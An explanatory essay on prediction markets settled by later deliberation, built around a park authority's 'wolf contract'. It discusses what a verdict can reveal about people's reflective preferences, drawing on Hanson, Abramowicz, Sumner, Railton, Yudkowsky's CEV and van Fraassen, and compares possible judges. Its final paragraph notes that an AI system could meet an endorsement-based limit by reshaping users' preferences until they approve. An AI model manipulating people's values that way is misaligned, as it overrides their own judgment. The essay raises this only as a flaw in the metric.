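# Prediction markets settled by later deliberation, as a measure of what people would endorse on reflection

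## What a market settled by later judgment is

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a later outcome. Most such markets concern events that anyone can check, such as who wins an election. A smaller group of proposals is for judgment-settled markets, where the payout depends on an opinion. Some years after a decision, a panel, an auditor or a surveyed public says whether it was right, and the contracts pay accordingly. The judge is whoever gives the opinion, the verdict is the opinion as recorded, and settlement is fixing the outcome and paying the holders. Proponents hope that today's price can serve as an estimate of what people would think of the decision once they had looked into it properly.

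### Prices, subsidies and scoring rules

The simplest contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. In January 2008, a contract on the Intrade exchange that would pay out if John McCain won the Republican presidential nomination cost about 58 cents per dollar of payout. The law professor Michael Abramowicz used this example to open *Michael Abramowicz, Guest-Blogging* (2008), a week of posts on Eugene Volokh's blog. Someone who put McCain's chance at 70 percent would value the contract at 70 cents and expect to gain 12 cents, on average, by buying it. Someone who put his chance at 50 percent would expect to gain 8 cents, on average, by selling it. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until the two balance, so people read a price of 58 cents as a 58 percent chance.

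The institution that issues the contracts does not have to bet on the outcome. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), the economist Robin Hanson described a bank that sells coupons in pairs, at $10 a pair. One coupon is worth $10 if it rains on Monday, and the other is worth $10 if it does not. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank already holds the money it will owe. Buyers then trade the coupons separately, and Hanson interpreted a price of $3.20 for the rain coupon as a 32 percent chance of rain.

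Whether the price equals traders' average belief depends on how they bet. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) show that it does if traders have logarithmic utility, a standard form of risk aversion in which each extra dollar matters less the richer one is, and the average is weighted by wealth. A trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q buys y(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) contracts at price p, or sells if that number is negative. Purchases and sales balance only when p is the wealth-weighted average of every trader's q. If three equally rich traders believe the probability is 40, 60 and 80 percent, the price is 60 cents. If the most confident trader's wealth doubles, the price rises to 65 cents.

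With other betting habits, the price can differ from the average belief. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who care nothing about risk and stake everything they have. At a price of 33 cents, a buyer gets about three contracts for each dollar risked, while a seller, who risks 67 cents on each contract, gets about one and a half. The market therefore balances only with twice as many sellers as buyers, so one can infer only that two thirds of the traders think the chance is below 33 percent. Their average belief could be anywhere from about 11 to about 55 percent. Wolfers and Zitzewitz answered that few people bet like this. They found that when traders are ordinarily cautious and their beliefs are spread over ten percentage points, the price is usually within a percentage point of the average belief. The gap is wider when the price is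 near $0 or $1 and when traders disagree more, as they may well do about a moral question.

Recent trading data also give reason for caution about very low and very high prices. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined about 588 million trades on the exchange Polymarket. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents on the dollar, so those long shots came in less often than their prices implied, at least where most of the money went. Purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents on the dollar. But the long-shot loss is statistically shaky, and it becomes a gain of 4.1 cents on the dollar when related contracts are grouped by event and each event counts equally. It is therefore safest to read a price of 5 cents as "unlikely" rather than as a precise probability of 5%.

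These markets work only if people trade. Without outside money, traders can win only what other traders lose, and sensible people hesitate to bet against a stranger who seems better informed. Elections attract enthusiasts anyway, but duller or more distant questions may not. Abramowicz found that Intrade offers on whether Imran Khan would become prime minister of Pakistan were so far apart that they were consistent with any probability between 10 and 90 percent. A sponsor can add a subsidy, which is money that lets informed traders expect a profit. The subsidy can reward people who post good offers, or it can fund an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to buy or sell and adjusts its price after each trade. Hanson noted that money spent on a market maker goes only to traders who move the price towards the final verdict.

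Hanson illustrates the effect of subsidies with an invented example. A science foundation spends millions subsidising markets on the mass of the neutrino. A laboratory sees a market price of about 5 percent on a high mass and spends $300,000 on an experiment. By the time it has a result, the price has slipped to 4 percent, but the experiment puts the chance at no more than 0.1 percent. The laboratory quietly bets against the high mass and then publishes. The price drops to 0.7 percent, and the laboratory clears $400,000 on its bets. The foundation has paid for research without choosing who should do it. The example explains why subsidies matter most for questions on which nobody yet knows much.

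A sponsor can also do without trading and pay forecasters by formula. A scoring rule sets a forecaster's pay by comparing the forecast with the outcome, and it is proper if honesty maximises expected pay. A simple rule can easily fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome, and a forecaster believes that the chance of a yes is 70 percent. The expected penalty is 0.42 for saying 70 but only 0.30 for saying 100, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Squaring the distance fixes this: the expected penalty is then 0.21 for saying 70, 0.30 for saying 100 and 0.25 for saying 50. The squared version is the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Trading profit lacks this property. *Foresight Arena*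 (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, points out that traders can raise profits by betting heavily on near-certainties, whatever their skill at prediction.

Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) introduced market scoring rules, which combine the two devices. They work as an automated market maker when many people trade and as a simple scoring rule when hardly anyone does, so a sponsor with an obscure question can get an estimate from one or two well-paid people.

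### Reflective preferences, and why a survey may miss them

A reflective preference is what a person or group would endorse given enough information, time and argument. For example, people take a doctor's advice partly because they suppose they would agree with it if they had the same training. Hanson observed that someone who argues a point is in effect offering to bet that the other side would agree after talking it through.

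A survey can accurately record what people say now, but that may differ from what they would say after reflection. Respondents answer in seconds and may lack the one fact that would change their answer. Finding that fact can take an evening, and they have no incentive to look for it, because one reply in a thousand barely moves the total and nobody checks later whether they still stand by it. A sponsor who wants the considered view has to get it some other way.

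The obvious way to find out what people would endorse on reflection is to give them the evidence and let them argue. That costs too much to do with everybody on every question. In his posts on Volokh's blog, Abramowicz described the resulting trade-off between a vote of the whole group, which is representative but poorly informed, and a small committee, which can inform itself but may not resemble the group.

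Judgment-settled markets try to avoid this by paying people to predict a considered judgment instead of asking them for a hasty one. Traders' payoffs don't depend on their own opinions, so someone who dislikes a policy but expects an informed panel to approve it can make money by buying. So can someone who knows a fact the panel is bound to learn, or who knows how people on such panels tend to think. Because trading sets a price before the panel deliberates, a sponsor can run many markets and hold full hearings on only a few questions, chosen at random after trading closes, and refund the trades on the rest.

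Abramowicz raised the objection to his own proposals that prediction is a poor substitute for voting when the vote is the main way of learning what people want, unless the predictors can learn this some other way. Traders who forecast a public's considered view will want to know its present view, so they will probably start with a survey.

### From scientific disputes to policy

Hanson proposed the forerunner of these markets, "idea futures", in 1990. He argued that universities reward researchers for being popular with colleagues today, when they ought to reward them for being right in the end. An idea future would be a bet on how a current scientific controversy later comes out, much as a corn future is a bet on the later price of corn. His best example is Alfred Wegener, who published the theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930. His theory won general acceptance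 only after the 1960s. With idea futures, Wegener could have opened a market that an official body of geologists would judge a century later, and offered to bet at odds that implied at least a 20 percent chance of vindication. Opponents would have had to put up money or let the 20 percent stand. Wegener or his children could have sold their bets at a profit as the evidence came in, without waiting for the geologists to rule.

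*Idea Futures*, a later and plainer version of Hanson's proposal, describes a futures market as a way to get an immediate consensus about a future consensus, which helps only if there will be a future consensus. Hanson thought that opinion on most questions of fact does converge, given evidence and honest study, and gave this as the reason for letting a panel's verdict settle a bet. He was less hopeful about religion and morals, and named the morality of abortion as a question on which opinion might not converge. Judgment-settled markets on policy raise moral questions of this kind. Traders may forecast a panel's verdict on such a question very accurately, but on Hanson's account there is less reason than on a question of fact to expect that a different, equally well-informed panel would have reached the same verdict.

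Abramowicz (2004) extended the idea from science to government in *Information Markets, Administrative Decisionmaking, and Predictive Cost-Benefit Analysis*. He proposed using a market to predict the result of a cost-benefit analysis carried out some years after an agency's decision. If nobody can tell in advance who will do the analysis, traders have to estimate what an average analyst would conclude, and current officials cannot skew the figures towards a policy they like.

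Two years later, in *Predictive Decisionmaking*, Abramowicz (2006) argued that this was one case of a general strategy. He used the title as a label for any legal arrangement in which an explicit prediction replaces a judgment about what is right, and pointed out that American courts already had one. Federal courts must often apply state law. When the state's highest court has not yet ruled on a question, the federal judge generally predicts how it would decide and rules that way. (The practice goes back to the 1938 Supreme Court case *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*, and some scholars think federal judges should work out the law for themselves instead.) A federal judge who predicts badly loses at most a little reputation, but other proposals give the predictor a financial stake. Robert Cooter and Winand Emons wanted to let lawyers ask an expert witness whether at least half of the experts in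 the field would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. After the trial, there would be some chance that one or more randomly chosen experts would be surveyed, and a witness who had predicted wrongly would face a penalty.

Abramowicz observes in that article that erratic judges do little harm, because traders forecast the average of what the possible judges would say. One eccentric verdict costs some trader money but doesn't change the decision. A bias that traders can predict does real harm, because they build it into the price. He also warns that a prediction is generally of a proxy for what matters, so even a perfect forecast can leave out something an ordinary decision-maker would have weighed.

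By 2008 he had developed what he called normative markets, which are settled by the judgment of someone picked at random from a group. He described them in the book *Predictocracy* and the posts that accompanied it, along with a five-step procedure for running them.

### The wolf contract

A park authority deciding whether to reintroduce wolves could open a market in a contract that residents will settle five years later, after full hearings. The contract pays $1 if they judge that the authority should have reintroduced wolves, and nothing if they judge that it should not have.

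The authority could have run markets on things it can count, such as sheep lost or visitors gained, but it would then have had to decide itself how many sheep a wolf pack is worth. In futarchy, Hanson's later scheme for government by prediction market, elected representatives set such weights in advance. Under the wolf contract, the residents do the weighing, so traders have to forecast both what will happen to the sheep and how much the residents will mind.

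Suppose the contract trades at 64 cents. Leaving aside the five-year wait, that means there is roughly a 64 percent chance of a yes, not that 64 percent of residents would approve. These can be very different. If traders are confident that 55 percent of residents would approve after the hearings, the contract is worth 55 cents when the verdict comes from one resident picked at random, but nearly a dollar when it comes from a majority vote of all residents.

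The basic description of the contract leaves much undecided. The authority has to make the following choices, roughly in this order, because each one limits those after it.

1. What should the verdict stand for? Residents could say whether bringing wolves back was sensible on what people knew at the time, or whether it turned out well. An outbreak of disease in the third year that nobody could have foreseen would pull the two answers apart.
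2. Who judges? It might be every resident, a sample, or a single person picked by lot, and someone has to decide whether a farmer at the park's edge counts for more than a commuter forty miles away.
3. What exactly does the contract say? Hanson's coupons specified the claim, the judge, the judging date, the criteria and the judge's fee. The wolf contract also needs a rule for a tied or missing verdict, and another for the case where the authority never releases any wolves and residents have only a hypothetical to judge.
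4. How does trading work? The authority must settle who may trade and how large a subsidy to pay. If it has many such questions, it must also settle what share of them will get real hearings.
5. What do the stakes earn while everyone waits? A trader who can get 4 percent a year elsewhere will pay only about 53 cents for a 64 percent chance of a dollar in five years, and anyone who reads that price as a probability will be eleven points out.
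6. What will the authority do with the price? It might follow it, or treat it as advice. It has to say which before trading opens, and it needs some way to stop the price, or the decision that came of it, from swaying the residents when they judge.

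## What the verdict can and cannot tell us about reflective preferences

The residents who settle the wolf contract will have lived with wolves for five years and sat through some days of hearings. The park authority would like to know the residents' reflective preference, but nobody will ever observe it. The hearings have to end, some evidence will go unheard, and no later event will reveal what a longer and better hearing would have concluded. A contract can pay only on an outcome that can be recorded, so this one pays on the verdict. Traders who want to make money will forecast the verdict, including any mistakes they expect in it.

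A more elaborate contract still cannot be settled by the reflective preference itself. A second panel could review the first panel's work, but its conclusion would be another verdict. A self-resolving market, which pays traders by comparing their forecasts with a later forecast in the same market, only replaces the verdict with a forecast. How badly the price can mislead the authority depends on what a reflective preference is and how far a verdict can differ from it.

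### Ideal advisers

What is good for people cannot simply be whatever they want, because someone may want to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. One alternative is that something is good for people if they would want it when fully informed. Several philosophers instead ask what the fully informed version of a person would advise the actual person to do. A post co-written by crazy88, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, explains why. Someone who plans to see a film has good reason to look up the showing times, but a fully informed version of that person already knows them and has no wish to look them up. In 1986 Peter Railton identified a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. Similarly, fully informed residents would have no use for a study of what wolves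 eat, but they might well advise the actual residents to pay for one.

Roderick Firth applied a related idea to morality in 1952, holding that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to a summary hosted by the Swiss university EPFL, Firth's observer knows every nonmoral fact, can picture all of them, has no stake in the matter, stays calm and consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth excluded moral facts because they would have made the definition circular. Richard Brandt used a similar observer mainly to test whether a moral judgment is correct, and was less concerned with what moral words mean.

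In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea from one person to everybody. He proposed humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" as the goal for a powerful AI. This is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had spent longer growing up together, and were "more the people we wished we were". According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what idealised people would want, repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole, and find the desires that converge.

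As crazy88's post emphasizes, Railton and Yudkowsky had different purposes. Railton was defining what is good for a person, so one clear case where his definition gives the wrong answer is a serious problem for it. Yudkowsky wanted a method by which an AI could find out what people value, and such a method can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Judgment-settled markets are also meant for finding out what people value, so their sponsors can tolerate some error if they know roughly how much there is.

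A long comment under crazy88's post compares the problem to writing a chess program. Telling the program to make good moves is useless, so the programmer has to specify which positions count as wins and can then write a program that searches for moves leading to them. Perfect play would take unlimited computing power, but the programmer at least knows what the real program is approximating. In a judgment-settled market, the verdict plays the role of checkmate because it gives traders a definite result to predict. Reflection has no such result, so if one panel deliberates for a week, another deliberates for a month, and they disagree, nobody can check which came closer to what people would endorse on reflection.

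### Whether reflection ends in one place

So far we have assumed that ideal reflection would lead to a single answer. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable, and crazy88's post sets out four of his objections. One is that a person's outlook changes over time, so the fully informed version of a woman at 30 may give different advice from the fully informed version of her at 60. It seems arbitrary to listen to only one of them, and nobody knows how much weight to give each one's wishes.

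Sobel's remaining objections start from the thought that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can spoil their judgment of another. He therefore imagined an adviser who lives each possible life in turn, forgets it before the next, and recovers every memory at the end. He doubted that suddenly remembering a life is much like living it, so the adviser might still misjudge. He also thought the process might drive the adviser mad. Finally, an adviser used to much better lives might see an ordinary life as most people would see life after severe brain damage, and recommend death.

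Connie Rosati also attacked full-information theories, in an article that Norlin (1995) reviewed. She argued that an adviser who fully understands how a blunt person's criticism feels to friends must have empathy. But the blunt person may have none, and may be unmoved by what the adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self craves it. Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. To appreciate both a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined insensitivity, the adviser would need a personality so changeable that it could not prefer either. Norlin replied that Rosati had not shown such an adviser to be impossible. He added that her arguments do not apply to theories that require people to know only what they are capable of knowing. A panel could come much closer to meeting that standard.

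The order in which people learn things may matter as well. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods and no bad logic. An altruist who learns that it would have this effect on him would call the change brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. If his values just are whatever ideal reflection would produce, no further fact settles which description is right. He could choose the process of reflection himself, but he may be as undecided about that as about everything else. Leaving the choice to his idealised self is circular, because identifying that self already requires a process. Carlsmith concludes that people cannot keep trying forever to approximate their idealised selves, and must sometimes simply choose. He does allow that different processes may produce many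 of the same values.

Groups have the further problem that their members disagree. *CEV*, a forum discussion of coherence and extrapolation, includes the argument that people are more alike in their concrete, immediate judgments than in their distant ideals: "The more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes." It suggests finding what people have in common before extrapolating. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* raises the more basic doubt that nobody has a theory of what makes something able to become wise, so it is only a guess that longer thought or better conversation would be enough. Experiments on deliberating groups can measure how far opinions move, but they cannot show whether the opinions have become wiser.

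Farmers and commuters around the park might therefore reach different conclusions on reflection. The same farmer might also reach different conclusions depending on whether the ecologist or the shepherd spoke first. In that case the residents have no single reflective preference until somebody specifies a process of deliberation.

The most promising reply is to use many processes. crazy88's post borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament made up of simulated versions of one person who have developed from different starting times and along different paths. They vote and trade with one another, which combines their views without anyone having to live every life. The choice of members matters, because if most paths lead to madness, a parliament selected at random will be mostly mad. A park authority could try a crude version by running several separate panels, with different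 witnesses in a different order. If the panels all reached the same verdict, the authority would have some reason to think that the path did not matter much on this question. If they split, it would have learned that a price based on any one panel was partly a forecast of how the choice and order of witnesses would affect the verdict.

### One price, many explanations

Even if every question has exactly one reflective answer, the price does not reveal it. Let R mean that residents would endorse the wolves on ideal reflection, and let V mean that the verdict is yes. The chance of a yes is then

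P(V) = P(R) × P(V | R) + P(not R) × P(V | not R).

The term P(V | R) is the chance that the judge says yes when yes is the right answer, and P(V | not R) is the chance that the judge says yes when yes is wrong. Suppose the judge is right 80 percent of the time in either case, and the chance of R is 90 percent. The chance of a yes is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. If we ignore the wait for payment, a perfectly accurate market will price the contract at 74 cents. It will set the same price if the judge never errs and the chance of R is 74 percent.

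Other combinations give 74 cents too, and some of them should change the authority's mind.

| Chance of a yes if R is true | Chance of a yes if R is false | Chance of R when the price is 74 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 74% |
| 90% | 10% | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 53% |
| 90% | 70% | 20% |

The last row describes a lenient judge, who approves most things whether or not they deserve it. Residents might behave like this when asked about a decision that the authority took five years ago and can hardly undo. With such a judge, we would expect a price of 74 cents for a policy that residents would probably reject on reflection.

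Errors that are equally likely in both directions do less harm. They pull the price towards 50 cents. If the judge is right 80 percent of the time, the price stays between 20 and 80 cents. But it remains on the correct side of 50 cents, so an authority that only wants to know whether R is more likely than not can still find out.

Past verdicts show how often judges say yes, but not how often they are wrong, because there is no better measure of reflective preferences to check them against. Doctors, by contrast, can learn how often a quick test for a disease is wrong by comparing it with a biopsy. Disagreement between judges gives some information about error rates. If two panels hear the same yes-or-no questions separately and disagree on 32 percent of them, one panel must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 16 percent. This method gives no upper limit, because panels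 that always agree may always be right or may share the same mistakes. With three or more panels, it is possible in principle to work out the error rates from the pattern of agreement, but only by assuming that the panels do better than chance and err independently, and their independence is usually in doubt.

If judges' errors are independent, adding judges quickly makes the majority more reliable. If each judge is right 80 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 90 percent of the time and a majority of eleven nearly 99 percent. With eleven judges, the price in the example rises from 74 to 89 cents, close to the true 90 percent chance of R. But if every judge grew up on the same frightening stories about wolves, adding a hundred more like them will not correct the bias they share. Traders who know the stories will price in their effect, which is Abramowicz's point about predictable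 bias, and the market will accurately forecast a prejudiced verdict.

### Betting on the laws of 2100

One response is to deny that R exists apart from V. The economist Scott Sumner took this position on the website Econlib in May 2019. Following the philosopher Richard Rorty, he saw no useful distinction between what is true and what people believe to be true. He proposed to find out whether eating meat is immoral by opening a market on whether the United States will have banned meat from live animals by 2100. Abortion could have a similar market.

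Sumner first considered asking the public, physicists or traders in 2008 how likely the Large Hadron Collider was to find the Higgs boson within ten years. He would have expected traders to do slightly better than physicists over hundreds of such questions, because traders can weigh each expert's opinion and allow for political bias. He saw no reason to treat moral questions differently from scientific ones, and thought it more certain that people in 2119 will still condemn murder than that they will still accept today's physics.

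The economist David Henderson answered that the market would give the probability of a ban but could not show what is moral. Sumner replied that it could not do so with certainty but would provide the "best guess". Another commenter, Bob Murphy, pointed out that law and morality can differ. Adultery is legal although most people think it wrong, and marijuana was still illegal in many places although Sumner presumably saw nothing wrong with it. Sumner accepted the distinction and said that his meat example would need more work.

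The example needs a good deal of work, because the contract's price can be far from the probability that Americans would condemn meat-eating on reflection. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that this probability is 60 percent. Suppose also that they would ban meat-eating in only a quarter of the cases where they would condemn it, and in 5 percent of the cases where they would not, for other reasons such as disease or climate. A contract that pays $1 if there is a ban is then worth 17 cents, and a reader who took the price as a moral estimate would put the chance of condemnation at 17 percent instead of 60.

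A commenter, J Mann, granted that a market would forecast the opinions of 2100 as well as anything could, but asked why that should matter to someone deciding what to eat today. People in 2100 will probably be richer and have better substitutes for meat, so they can condemn eating it without giving up much. Mann also saw no reason to prefer their opinions to those of the Americans of 3100 or the Incas of 500 BC. If later generations are wiser but harder to predict, there should be some best date to bet on, but nobody knows what it is. Sumner agreed that what is moral may change with circumstances, and suggested that war might be justifiable in a world of starvation. He thought this was a difficulty for almost any moral view. On deference, he said that as a voter he forms his own opinion and adds it to the total, but when he steps back he expects the majority to be right more often than he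 is.

Mark Z, another commenter, thought the argument circular, since people would ban meat because they believed it immoral, and on Sumner's account it would be immoral because they believed it. He added that if people were told that future generations will approve of exterminating ethnic groups, they would conclude that future generations are wicked rather than change their minds about extermination. Scott Young asked how Sumner could call later opinion *better* with nothing to measure it against. Sumner conceded that he had no objective benchmark, but told Mark Z that moral progress has made the world more peaceful and happy. He is then judging later opinion by outside standards, peace and happiness, so he too would have grounds for rejecting a verdict from 2100 that led to war and misery.

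The wolf contract avoids the worst of this, because the authority asks residents directly for their judgment instead of inferring it from a law. Mann's question about the date still applies, since residents may approve of the wolves in the fifth year and regret them in the tenth.

### Endorsement that lasts

Beyond approval on one date, the authority might want to know whether there is some point after which people who kept deliberating would always endorse the wolves. This is a claim about a limit, which makes it hard to bet on. Even after ten years of approval, opinion could turn in the eleventh, and ten years of rejection would not rule out lasting approval that begins later.

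In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) study bets on sentences that combine "there is" with "for every". They begin with easier sentences. "Bob will die" is verifiable, since people will find out if it is true, so a contract can pay $1 when he dies. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, so a contract can pay $1 at once on condition that the holder returns the money if Bob dies. Neither kind of contract works for the combined sentences. They observe that real markets on such questions in mathematics often end up forecasting whether somebody will prove a statement, which is different from whether it is true. Similarly, a market settled by later deliberation forecasts the verdict, which may differ from what people would endorse on reflection.

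Checking the claim over longer and longer finite stretches can give the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this with the sentence "there is a number at least as large as every number". The sentence is false, but it becomes true when restricted to the numbers up to 100, because 100 is at least as large as all of them. The same happens at any other cut-off, so someone who checked ever larger ranges would find the sentence true every time.

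Something similar happens with the wolf question. Suppose that in year 20 the authority asks whether there has been a date since which every verdict was yes. The answer is yes whenever the latest verdict is yes, because the date can be year 20 itself, and no otherwise. The test was supposed to measure lasting endorsement, but it measures only the most recent opinion, so a public that changed its mind every year would pass it every other year.

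Their paper also proves a general limit on the formulas a computer could use to value a contract on a sentence at each date. No such formula can make the value approach $1 for every true sentence and zero for every false one in a class that includes all sentences with four alternating layers of "there is" and "for every". The same holds for scoring rules. The claim about lasting endorsement has only two layers, so this proof does not apply to it.

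No formula that values the wolf contract each year from the verdicts so far can be right about every possible public. Suppose a perverse public approves every year until the value passes 90 cents, disapproves once, and then repeats the pattern. If the value always recovers, the public disapproves infinitely often, so the claim that it will eventually approve for ever is false, but the value never settles at zero. If at some stage the value stays at or below 90 cents, the public goes on approving for ever, so the claim is true, but the value never reaches $1. Real publics are less perverse, and someone who knows how often settled opinion reverses can reasonably treat twenty years of steady approval as good evidence that it will last, though this is a judgment about people that nobody can write into the contract as a proof.

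Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a game instead of a formula. A Verifier defends the sentence and a Falsifier tries to refute it. At each "there is", the Verifier names a finite list of examples, and at each "for every", the Falsifier names a finite list of challenges, until they reach a claim that anyone can check. The winner gets $1, and traders bid to play the Verifier. In a wolf version simplified to use single dates, the buyer might name year 12 as the point from which approval will hold, and the seller might answer with year 30. The contract then depends only on the verdict in year 30.

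In the theoretical version, where the traders are computer programs, the price of every sentence settles in the long run. It goes to $1 if some program for the Verifier can beat every program for the Falsifier, and to $0 if some program for the Falsifier can beat every program for the Verifier. For all other sentences, the result doesn't establish what the price means. Traders also lack the usual incentive to bid up to the probability that the sentence is true, because the seat is worth only what its holder can win with it. Someone who is sure that the wolves will win lasting approval may still pay little for the seat if they can't tell which date to name or if a safe date is too far off. The paper also mentions that, in real markets, good players may cost more to find on one side than on the other.

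These results apply to reflection only by analogy. The theorems are about sentences of logic and programs with unlimited time, whereas residents die, their children face a different park, and the number of hearings is finite. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave what they call "subjective" sentences for future work. Their example is "Bob committed the crime", which no future observation will reveal directly. People find it meaningful because it is connected with things they can observe, such as whether evidence turns up or office supplies go missing. A reflective preference might be treated in the same way, as a hidden cause of the verdicts of several panels, the results of later surveys and people's willingness to undo the decision, although that cause might turn out to be a shared prejudice.

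### What the price can still support

The safest claim is that a well-run market estimates what a particular judge will say, on a particular date, after a particular procedure. We need a reason to trust that later opinion before we can infer from it what anyone should think now. The philosopher van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defended a principle called Reflection that supplies one, at least for a person's own opinions. In its general form, a person's present opinion should lie within the range of opinions he thinks he may hold later. In the stricter form, for someone with exact probabilities, today's probability should equal the average of the possible later ones, each weighted by its chance.

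Van Fraassen illustrates the principle with a weather forecaster who announces a 50 percent chance of rain in the evening. Suppose that, under the forecaster's own rules, any overnight data will bring the figure below 20 percent by morning. Then the evening forecast is flawed, whether or not it rains. The principle also follows from the standard rule for learning from evidence, under which today's probability is the average of the probabilities that the possible findings would lead to. Van Fraassen extends the principle to values. Suppose a boy will trade three marbles for one block now, and knows that in a year he will trade nine blocks to get the three marbles back. He can foresee losing eight blocks for nothing.

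The best reason to care about the price of a judgment-settled market is that a resident who regards the coming hearings as a sound way to make up her mind should already believe what she expects, on average, to believe after them. But a yes-or-no contract does not quite measure that average. Suppose she thinks the hearings are equally likely to leave her 90 percent or 30 percent confident that the wolves were a good idea. Her present confidence should be 60 percent. If she is the judge, and says yes whenever her confidence is above half, a contract that pays $1 for a yes is worth 50 cents, while one that pays a cent for each percentage point of her stated confidence is worth 60 cents.

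The principle fails, or needs defending, where people expect to change their minds for bad reasons. Ulysses knows that when he hears the Sirens he will believe that steering for the rocks leads to peace and happiness, so he has himself tied to the mast. A diner knows that after a bottle or two of wine he will feel confident that he can drive. Someone who is sure they ate a croissant this morning expects that in a year they will have forgotten and will think it unlikely. According to *Reflections on reflection* (1994), David Christensen and other critics took such cases to show that the principle has unpalatable consequences.

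Richard Jeffrey proposed to limit the reflection principle to changes of mind that the person regards as reasonable. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, likewise describes the original principle as concerning learning, or favourable changes in general. Van Fraassen preferred not to limit it. He argued that words spoken under hypnosis or torture do not express the speaker's opinions, so the principle does not apply to them. He thought that integrity commits people who keep control of their minds to changing their opinions only in ways they can now endorse. As for the croissant, a sensible person will have no definite opinion a year later about that particular morning.

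On either account, whether someone should defer to a later verdict depends on how the judge reaches it. The principle is also about a person's own future opinions, so a resident who applies it to a panel of strangers has to assume that they will learn roughly what she would have learned and care about roughly what she cares about. If traders expect residents to approve of the wolves because sheep losses will be small, she has good reason to follow the forecast. She has much less reason if traders expect approval because the farmers who lost sheep will have moved away before anyone asks them.

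## Choosing the judge

The price of the wolf contract forecasts the verdict of whichever judge the park authority names, so even a perfect forecast is useless if the judge is badly chosen. Proposed judges include the affected person's later self, a group member picked by lot, a deliberating panel, professional auditors, the public of a later decade and an AI model. They differ in cost, in what they know, and in how far the decision can change their minds before they judge it. This last difference is easiest to see when the judge is the affected person's later self.

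### The person's own later self

In the blog post *Repudiation Markets*, Hanson considered choices about people who cannot weigh in. A patient may be unconscious, or a traveller may be too far away for even a light-speed message to arrive in time. Ideally the person approves a procedure for making the choice beforehand, but a small child cannot. Hanson suggested a market on whether the person will later repudiate the choice. Guardians could reject options with a high predicted chance of repudiation, or compare many options and take the one with the lowest. One reader gave the example of a daughter who screamed when she was vaccinated, and whose father told her that one day she would thank him for not having rubella.

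The later self has an obvious claim to be the judge because it has lived with the results. Psychiatry has some evidence on how such judgments turn out, because researchers have followed up with patients who were admitted to hospital against their will. According to *Coercion in psychiatric care*, staff widely believe that these patients will be grateful afterwards, an idea known as the "thank you" test. The article cites a review in which 33 to 81 percent of patients later called their admission justified or their treatment beneficial.

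*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports on involuntary patients in ten European countries. Of the 1,353 interviewed after three months, 62.6 percent approved of their admission, but the researchers reached only two thirds of their sample. The figure for the whole sample would be about 42 percent if everyone they missed had disapproved, and 75 percent if everyone they missed had approved. About one in nine of those interviewed were still in hospital, where they may not have felt free to complain. Approval was 57.7 percent among patients whom staff had medicated by force and 64.6 percent among the others, so some may have been judging how the hospital treated them as well as whether it should have admitted them.

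The result may also depend on how things turned out. Many of the patients interviewed for *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* disliked inpatient treatment but later acknowledged that they had needed it, and the study cites earlier work in which acceptance depended on how far patients had recovered. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, cites a lower figure from an English study, in which only 40 percent of the involuntary patients interviewed after a year thought their admission was justified. The English and European studies covered different patients, so they cannot show that approval fades between three months and a year. But they do show that we can't reliably predict that any one patient will later approve.

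The vaccine doesn't change the daughter's opinion of rubella, but some choices change the opinions of the person who will later judge them. Suppose a sect raises a boy to believe that doubt is a sin. The more thoroughly the sect succeeds, the less likely he is to reject his upbringing, so an accurate market would rank the most effective indoctrination as the best upbringing.

Ordinary adaptation causes a milder version of the problem. A girl whose parents move her from Peru to Norway at the age of four will probably be glad of it at twenty, because her friends and her language are there. If they had stayed, she would probably be glad of that too. Two conditional markets might put her chance of repudiating the choice at 4 percent if they go and 5 percent if they stay, which hardly helps the parents decide. Parents, similarly, can be glad of a child even if they had good reason to wait. *Transformative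 Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman 2015) defends relying on what parents say about parenthood, but discusses the objection that their testimony is unreliable because they are glad their own children exist.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) meets the same difficulty in setting limits for AI systems that influence their users. It defines reflective endorsement from the person's preferences at a final date T. An AI system's behaviour is acceptable on this count if D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε, where τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at T, D measures how dissatisfied someone with those preferences would be with τ, and ε is the dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. The sect passes this test easily, because it has changed the person's preferences until D is close to zero.

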